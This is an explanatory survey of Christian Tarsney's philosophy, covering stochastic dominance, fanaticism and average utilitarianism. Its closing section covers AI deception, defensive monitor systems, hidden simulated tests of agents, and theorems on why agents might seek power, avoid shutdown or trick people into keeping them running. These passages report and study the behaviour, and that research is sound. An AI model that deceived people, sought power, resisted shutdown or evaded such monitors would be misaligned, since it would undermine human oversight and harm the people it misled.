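Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to replace expected value entirely with stochastic dominance, and prefers to keep dominance as a backup for when expected values fail. The objection seems fair when neither option dominates but one has a far higher expected value, since Tarsney's original theory then permits either. It does not affect the weaker claim that every good decision theory should at least rule out dominated options, which is enough for Tarsney's practical conclusions.

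### Why the longtermist case is borderline

In his short book *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) gives a rule of thumb for choosing between a sure gain and a small chance of an astronomical one. The long shot dominates if its probability of success is greater than the sure gain divided by the interquartile range of background value (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles).

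The alternative to the pandemic grant is to save 333 lives for certain. If the grant has a 10⁻⁸ probability of success, it dominates when the interquartile range of our background uncertainty is above about 33 billion lives. At 10⁻¹⁸, the range must be above 3 × 10²⁰ lives. In a footnote to *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney calls such cases borderline for this kind of reason. He thinks our background uncertainty is probably large enough that even people who reject fanaticism must choose the grant if it has the higher expected value, but he accepts that other reasonable estimates could reverse this.

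He is more confident in the book, where he considers how to spend $3,500, enough to save about one life through public health. Todd's estimate of the cost of reducing extinction risk implies that this sum has a 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance of preventing extinction. A more cautious calculation, based on risks from biotechnology, gives 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. Tarsney assumes only a 1% chance that survival would lead to an astronomically good future, which divides both figures by 100. The interquartile range would then have to be about 3 × 10¹¹ lives on Todd's estimate, or 7 × 10¹⁴ on the cautious one.

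Only about 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, so uncertainty about their welfare is unlikely to be enough to make spending on extinction risk dominate. Tarsney also counts past animals, whose numbers and average welfare are much less certain, and assumes that an average vertebrate matters at least one ten-thousandth as much as a human. On this basis, he thinks such spending very likely dominates. Someone who gives fish much less weight and doubts that there are many aliens could reasonably disagree.

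### The argument against anti-fanaticism

Many people think it is irrational to accept extreme gambles, not just permissible to refuse them. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that this view is untenable once it is stated in a form that covers real decisions.

Philosophers usually discuss a choice between a sure good and a tiny chance of a much greater one. But a voter's candidate has a reasonable chance of winning either way, and her vote raises it slightly. To cover such cases, Tarsney's general version of anti-fanaticism concerns small changes in probability. It holds that for some large enough improvement and some small enough probability, you should always prefer making the improvement for certain to shifting that much probability from any outcome to any better one. For example, you might always prefer saving 1,000 lives for certain to shifting a one-in-a-million probability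 from one outcome to another, however much better the second is.

The problem is easier to see with a threshold of one in four instead of one in a million. The table shows how many thousands of lives each lottery saves in four equally likely states of the world.

| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
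| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| A again | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each move down the table saves 1,000 more lives in every state but gives up 4,000 in one of them. The anti-fanatic must prefer B to A, C to B and D to C, but must also prefer A to D. A threshold of one in a million leads to the same cycle, with a million states and a million steps.

The argument has three premises, and an anti-fanatic could reject any of them.

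**Preferences should not go in a circle.** Tarsney thinks this premise is the easiest to give up. If a person ignores probability differences below one in a million, her preferences need not contain any circle shorter than a million steps, so she would be hard to exploit. But if she had to choose among all the lotteries in the circle at once, she would always prefer another lottery to the one she picked.

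According to the minimal dominance principle, if one outcome is better than another, you should prefer getting the better one for certain. An anti-fanatic could reply that once the world is good enough, it is rational not to care about further improvements. She would then have no preference between two excellent worlds that differ only in whether one more person is rescued.

**There is no best or worst outcome.** It is hard to deny this by claiming that some possible world is perfect if giving somebody one more happy day would always make the world a little better.

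Two popular ways of avoiding fanaticism satisfy all three premises, so neither avoids it in general. One is to maximize expected utility, where utility approaches an upper limit but never reaches it. If the future will probably be excellent, saving another 1,000 lives hardly raises utility, and a minute reduction in extinction risk may count for more. The other is to ignore the extreme tails of each lottery. Ignoring the worst 0.01% of outcomes doesn't affect the choice of whether to reduce extinction risk from 10% to 9.9999%.

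This also weakens Tarsney's own tail-cutting test. The pandemic grant looks extreme under the test because he applies it to the difference the grant makes, but in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* he argues that we should care about how well things turn out rather than about the difference we make.

### The middle position

Tarsney recommends the view that rationality requires neither fanaticism nor anti-fanaticism. On this view, a rational person can have incomplete preferences, with no settled preference between a sure good and a remote chance of something vastly better.

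In the book, Tarsney also argues that full fanaticism is irrational, using a version of the St. Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the prize grows with each toss. If the prizes grow fast enough, a fanatic will prefer the game to every prize in it. Suppose she can choose between two such games, one with slightly better prizes however the coin falls. If she takes the better game, she will later be able to swap her prize for a new game that is worse than either. She knows she would swap any prize she won, so she takes the slightly worse game. Yet she could have taken the better one and refused the swap. Tarsney thinks the fanatic's best reply is that nobody can avoid every such trap when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. He finds the reply respectable but still counts the trap heavily against fanaticism.

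This position is compatible with his views on dominance because it concerns only what is permissible in principle, before considering background uncertainty. Once that uncertainty is included, dominance leaves you much less freedom in practice and may require you, for example, to fund work on extinction risk. But there is also a tiny chance that you are carrying a new pathogen that will end humanity unless you avoid restaurants and wear protective equipment to work. Expected value could require those precautions, but dominance probably does not, because they reduce the risk by so little relative to the burden they impose.

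Incomplete preferences may offer too little guidance, and they seem to allow someone to exchange A for B and then B for a slightly worse version of A. Tarsney answers that a rational person will not form a plan whose result another available plan dominates. In *Share the Sugar*, however, he, Harvey Lederman and Dean Spears argue that no two outcomes are incomparable in value. The two positions are consistent, since a person could rank all outcomes and still have no preference between some lotteries over them, but Tarsney needs a reason to accept incomplete preferences over lotteries while rejecting incomparability between outcomes.

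### Averages and background populations

People unaffected by our choices also matter for population ethics. In the earlier example, average utilitarianism preferred ten people at welfare level 8 to thirty people at level 5. Now suppose that these are two groups we could add to a background population of a trillion, whose average welfare is 1. Adding *n* people with average welfare *a* to *Z* people with average welfare *w* changes the overall average by

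n(a − w) / (Z + n).

When *Z* is very large, the denominator is almost the same for both groups, so only *n*(*a* − *w*) matters. Its value is 10 × 7 = 70 for the smaller group and 30 × 4 = 120 for the larger, so the average view now favours the larger group.

Tarsney and Thomas develop this point in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2024). With a large enough background population, average utilitarianism ranks additions to it almost exactly as a critical-level view does. On such a view, an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a certain level, here *w*. If most past creatures were animals with welfare close to zero, the average view would rank additions much as the total view does and could give human survival similar importance.

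The result depends on the background population being much larger than the population we can affect, which may be false if humanity could settle the galaxy. As *n* grows, the change in the average approaches *a* − *w*, while the total keeps rising.

One might instead take the result as an objection to averaging, because the welfare of ancient Egyptians should not affect whether it is good to have a child today. Kalle Grill tries to avoid this problem by averaging within each generation and adding the averages. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Michael Geruso and Spears reply that, under his view, the value of a new life would still depend on other lives that seem irrelevant.

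Average utilitarianism also has trouble with very small populations. In *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, Tarsney considers solipsism, the hypothesis that you are the only being with welfare. Suppose you can give yourself a benefit of 1 or give other people benefits totaling 1,000. If solipsism is false and there are 10¹⁰ people, helping the others raises average welfare by 1,000/10¹⁰ = 10⁻⁷. If solipsism is true, helping yourself raises it by 1. An average utilitarian who maximizes expected value should therefore help herself if her credence in solipsism is above about 10⁻⁷. If past animals are counted too, bringing the total to 10¹³ beings, the threshold falls to 10⁻¹⁰.

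Tarsney leaves open whether this refutes average utilitarianism, supports egoism or shows that the view needs its own decision theory. An average utilitarian could say that a credence of zero in solipsism is reasonable, but that seems overconfident. She could also divide expected total welfare by the expected number of people, in which case she should help the others. But this rule can badly misrank options. Suppose a fair coin decides between two states. Option X yields one person at welfare 10 on heads and a hundred people at 0 on tails. Option Y yields a hundred people at 9 on heads and one person at −1 on tails. X has the higher average either way, but under the rule X scores about 0.1 and Y scores 8.9.

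If the universe contains infinitely many people, ordinary totals and averages may not rank our options at all. Tarsney and Wilkinson argue in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that we can probably extend the total view to such cases, for example by adding up only the differences between two outcomes. They also argue that much of the case for longtermism would still hold.

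## Deception and power-seeking by AI systems

Even the minimal form of longtermism that Greaves and Tarsney defend would direct much more effort towards risks from AI. Tarsney has written one paper on how AI systems might mislead people and another on whether they would seek power.

### What counts as deception

The usual definition of deception requires a speaker to intend to give someone a false belief. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, finds this hard to apply to AI because philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions. There may also be no human who intends to deceive. If a political campaign has a model write individual text messages to voters, some messages may be misleading without anyone on the staff knowing.

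Tarsney also thinks we should hold AI systems to stricter standards than people. We let a car maker advertise its safety award without mentioning that a competitor won one from a more credible organization. This does limited harm because buyers expect it and people are roughly equally persuasive. An AI system could hold tailored conversations with millions of people at once, or learn to mislead them very effectively without saying anything that would count as dishonest in a person. People may also come to trust it as blindly as Tarsney trusts his navigation app, which could easily route him past particular billboards.

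His definitions therefore depend only on a statement's effects. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative if it tends to do the same to her behaviour. Conditions are semi-ideal if she has seen all the relevant information available to humanity, such as everything on the public internet, and has had enough time to think, given the question's difficulty.

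Suppose a voter thinks there is a 40% chance that a tax cut will raise prices, and would settle on 60% under semi-ideal conditions. A message that lowers her estimate to 30% or raises it to 90% is deceptive, even if it contains no falsehood, because it leaves her further from 60% than she started.

Semi-ideal conditions do not guarantee good reasoning, so a true and well-supported statement can count as deceptive. A man might distrust doctors so much that he would still think a safe vaccine dangerous after reading all the evidence. If a chatbot persuaded him that the vaccine is safe, its statement would count as deceptive. Tarsney does not assume good reasoning because someone would have to decide what it recommends, and AI systems would then end up promoting the beliefs of their developers or regulators. He wants to rule out, for example, a system that hides evidence of side effects so that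 people will reach the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe. The hard case of the distrustful man matters less if evaluators judge a system by its effects on many people, as Tarsney suggests, than if they judge single statements.

### Two safeguards

To test a model directly, evaluators would have to compare people's beliefs before and after reading its output with the beliefs they endorse after long investigation. Tarsney thinks this would take thousands of hours for a single model, and companies can cheaply produce many variants. He therefore proposes "defensive systems", AI systems that check what other AI systems write and attach notes with missing context. Developers could train one by rewarding notes that move readers towards the conclusions people reach when they investigate for themselves.

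Whoever trains the defensive system could gain influence over what everyone believes. Tarsney would make such notes compulsory only with very strong assurances of political neutrality, which might require feedback from a random sample of the population. Without those assurances, companies could adopt the notes voluntarily, or charities could offer them as browser plugins, though the people most easily misled may not install them.

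His other safeguard is "extreme transparency". Anyone who publishes AI-generated content would have to disclose the exact version of the model, the prompt and the full unedited output. Readers could then see whether a campaign had asked for misleading text or quoted the model selectively. This would be hard to enforce. A few sentences may be too short to hold that much information in a hidden watermark, so Tarsney prefers that AI companies keep records of what their models produce. But that works only while a few companies control the dangerous models, because someone who runs a model on their own computer leaves no such record.

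Tarsney thinks these measures could also help against agents with goals of their own, which might trick people into connecting them to the internet or leaving them switched on. A defensive system has some advantage even over a more capable agent, because people are generally easier to lead towards the beliefs they would hold on reflection than away from them, and because a liar has to keep its story consistent. However, a dangerous agent might need to succeed only once or twice.

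Developers should therefore also use defensive systems to test agents before release. Defensive systems have no natural advantage in this task, so Tarsney suggests giving them artificial ones. Developers could hide the defensive system's existence from the agent, tell the agent little about its surroundings, and run thousands of simulated temptations, such as a conversation with a corruptible military officer, erasing the agent's memory after each. For this to work, the agent must not realize that it is in a simulation, and the defensive system must be capable without having aims of its own. Tarsney regards the scheme as one layer of defence and thinks that making agents trustworthy in the first place remains essential.

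### Why agents might seek power

An agent could seek power over people without valuing power for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that some things, called convergent instrumental goals, are useful for almost any final goal, so most intelligent agents will pursue them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee, which has a reason to keep itself running because it can't fetch the coffee if it is shut down. Other candidates are gaining resources, gaining information and keeping one's final goals unchanged.

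In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats most of these as forms of power. He notes that the argument from power-seeking to catastrophe needs two more premises. One is that developers cannot be confident, before releasing an agent, that they have trained it not to seek power. The other is that a superhuman agent that wanted power would endanger humanity. He defends neither premise and asks only whether power is a convergent instrumental goal.

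In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a finite decision tree, in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches a final outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice, which determines a lottery over outcomes. The agent maximizes expected utility, so when it chooses between two branches, it takes the one that gives access to the lottery it values most.

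To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney imagines drawing its utilities at random. He calls the result a random agent and assumes only three things about the draw:

- No outcome is favoured, so swapping utilities between outcomes never makes an assignment more or less likely.
- Every range of possible utilities has some chance of coming up.
- There is no chance that the agent values all outcomes equally, since it would then have no goals.

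A random agent picks at random when two options are tied.

Tarsney then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose an agent must choose between two positions, X and Y, and X ranks higher by some standard. The standard is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose X as Y, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose X, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses X with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every way of drawing utilities that meets the three conditions.

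### Four definitions of power

Tarsney treats an agent's power as the set of lotteries it can bring about. He considers four ways in which one set can be larger than another.

| Relation | X gives more power than Y if | Convergence | Proposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | Strict | 1 |
| Interiority | Y's lotteries all lie strictly inside X's set, with room to move in every direction | Absolute | 2 |
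| Permuted inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more, once we relabel the outcomes | Weak only | 3 |
| Permuted interiority | Y's lotteries all lie strictly inside X's set once we relabel the outcomes | Strict | 4 |

As an example of inclusion, suppose Y leads to outcome *a* for certain, while X lets the agent choose between *a* and *b*. An agent that prefers *b* chooses X, while an agent that prefers *a* can get it either way and so picks between X and Y at random. If agents never value *a* and *b* equally, a random agent chooses X three-quarters of the time.

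Interiority gives a stronger result. Suppose option Y gives three outcomes equal chances, and option X starts with the same chances but lets the agent shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose X.

Relabelling is useful because two positions can offer equally wide choices over different outcomes. Tarsney uses the following case to show why permuted inclusion is not strictly convergent.

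| Option | Chance of outcome 1 | Chance of outcome 2 | Chance of outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2, Up becomes identical to the first Down lottery. Down therefore gives more power, since it also offers a second lottery. But outcome 3 has the same chance in every lottery, so the agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2. Each preference is equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't make the agent more likely to go down.

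Permuted interiority avoids this problem. If going down also let the agent adjust all three chances slightly, an agent that valued outcomes 1 and 2 almost equally would go down to make that adjustment. Down would then be more likely than Up, although agents that strongly preferred outcome 1 would still go up.

### Why no complete ranking works

These four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no standard can rank every pair and still predict which position a random agent is more likely to choose.

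Suppose there are three outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. Option B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5 and leaves the others at 1/5 each. An agent that is easy to please might have utilities (0, 1, 1). It can rule out the bad outcome under A for an expected utility of 1, but gets at most 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5 under B, so it chooses A. An agent that is hard to please might have utilities (1, 0, 0). It gets at most 1/2 under A and 3/5 under B, so it chooses B.

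Tarsney's three conditions allow a draw in which nearly all agents are easy to please and another in which nearly all are hard to please. Easy-to-please agents choose A and hard-to-please agents choose B, so any standard that compares the two options will fail for at least one of these draws. For example, one natural measure of power is the average, over every possible set of outcomes, of the highest probability the agent can give that set. A scores about 0.69 on this measure and B scores 0.65, yet the hard-to-please agents choose B.

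We can predict the agent's choice if we have more information about its goals. If each utility is independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the agent chooses A whenever its middle outcome is more than a third of the way up from its worst to its best, which happens two-thirds of the time. Tarsney leaves such calculations to future work because they depend on assumptions we can't justify without knowing more about the agent.

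Absolute power is an exception. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can always get its favourite, so no other position can be better for it. Tarsney argues that near-absolute power must be almost as attractive, because small changes in the probabilities an agent can give to outcomes change its expected utility only slightly.

Suppose option C lets the agent give any outcome a 98% chance and leaves the others at 1% each. Every agent with preferences chooses C over B. The hard-to-please agent also chooses C over A, by 0.98 to 0.5. The easy-to-please agent still prefers A, but only by 1 to 0.99. Near-absolute power is therefore not fully exempt from Proposition 5, though the difference is very small for agents that turn it down. With evenly distributed utilities, about 98% of agents would choose C over A.

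How hard agents would try to get such power depends on what they already have. Suppose they have option B, and a failed attempt to get C would leave them with utility 0. The hard-to-please agent would try if its chance of success were above about 61%, and the easy-to-please one if it were above about 81%. Tarsney concludes that convergence will be most informative if some AI systems have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. We may learn little from it if they have many rivals, as powerful people do now.

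### Objections to the theorems

The closest precedent for Tarsney's results is a set of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Thorstad (2026) explains and criticizes them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Turner's agent moves forever among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. If one state leads to more possible futures than another, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour the first as favour the second. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave, so agents will tend to avoid it. Tarsney's agents can have any utilities over final outcomes, so his results don't depend on adding up rewards over time.

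Thorstad objects that this makes the danger too easy to remove. He imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that agents will tend to enter it. One could answer that Dreamland's states are too similar to count separately, but then counting options no longer shows that agents avoid shutdown. Tarsney's first condition seems open to the same objection. If there are 98 outcomes in which the agent counts sheep and two in which it runs the world, its favourite will be one of the sheep outcomes 98% of the time, unless there are ties.

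Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends without cost, it is trivially useful, but so are cost-free birthday candles. Tarsney, whose definitions of power do not depend on the agent's particular ends, makes two replies. First, his results imply that agents may accept costs to gain power. Under interiority, any agent with preferences will accept a small enough risk to gain it. Second, his results support more specific claims. A surviving agent could usually get the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing, so survival gives at least as much power as death. Free information never reduces an agent's power, since the agent can ignore it.

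These replies answer the charge of triviality, but they assume that an agent can reach the same outcome by different routes. Gallow thinks we should allow agents to care about the route too, so that dying and surviving but doing nothing count as different outcomes. Then no two branches share any outcomes, and permuted inclusion is the only one of Tarsney's four relations that can still rank them. That leaves weak convergence, which is compatible with even odds.

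Gallow's results conflict with Tarsney's view less than his title suggests. He finds that random desires are equally likely to favour either act in a single choice between two, but that in a series of choices they favour keeping options open. If an agent with random desires can take one prize today or wait and choose among nine others, it will wait nine times out of ten. He denies that this amounts to self-preservation, because an agent might choose Russian roulette over a safe option if surviving gave it further choices. He also finds that agents will often prefer to keep their current desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the stronger claim that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. Tarsney avoids this dispute by assuming that his agents are certain their goals will not change.

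A further question is how much power an agent would want. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. Extreme resources are better than none for almost any goal, but an agent will rarely face that choice, and extreme resources are often no better than moderate ones. You are as likely to be able to buy a stick of gum with $1 as with $1 million. This argument works well for modest goals, but Tarsney's agents would take even a slight increase in their chance of success if they gave up nothing to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that AI systems might want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, much as states seek power without wiping out all their rivals.

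Thorstad thinks the argument for catastrophe needs this stronger claim, that many kinds of agent would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The 2026 version of his paper does not discuss Tarsney's theorems, but an objection in an earlier version, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), applies to them directly. The objection is that people will design these agents, so we need to know which goals design and training are likely to produce, and we can't learn that from random goals. In the newer version he gives a human analogy. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives an equally possible set of values, but it does not follow that he could easily have had those values.

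He adds that language models already understand much of morality. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible reasons. This is evidence that a model knows what people want, but weaker evidence that it would act on that knowledge when it had something to gain by not doing so.

Tarsney largely agrees about design, saying he has given no reason to think that real agents will have random goals. He is also unsure how much weight the whole argument for catastrophe deserves. He admits that some agents might be averse to seeking power, which would rule out absolute convergence. But he suspects that the weaker forms would still hold, since someone who knows nothing about an agent should think it just as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it.

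Agents can also gain power without taking it from others. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would defer to anyone who asked for a particular topping, each of them has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer, and Tarsney leaves open exactly when that gives them a reason to disempower each other.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022, later updated), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann cite a 2023 finding that language models trained to maximize their reward in a game took the most power-seeking actions. They warn that punishing such behaviour whenever people notice it might teach a system to seek power more discreetly.

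Another approach is to make agents "corrigible", meaning that they remain open to correction, shutdown or modification if they go astray (Nayebi, 2026). Tarsney lists formalizing corrigibility among his research interests in his Foresight Institute profile, *Christian Tarsney*.
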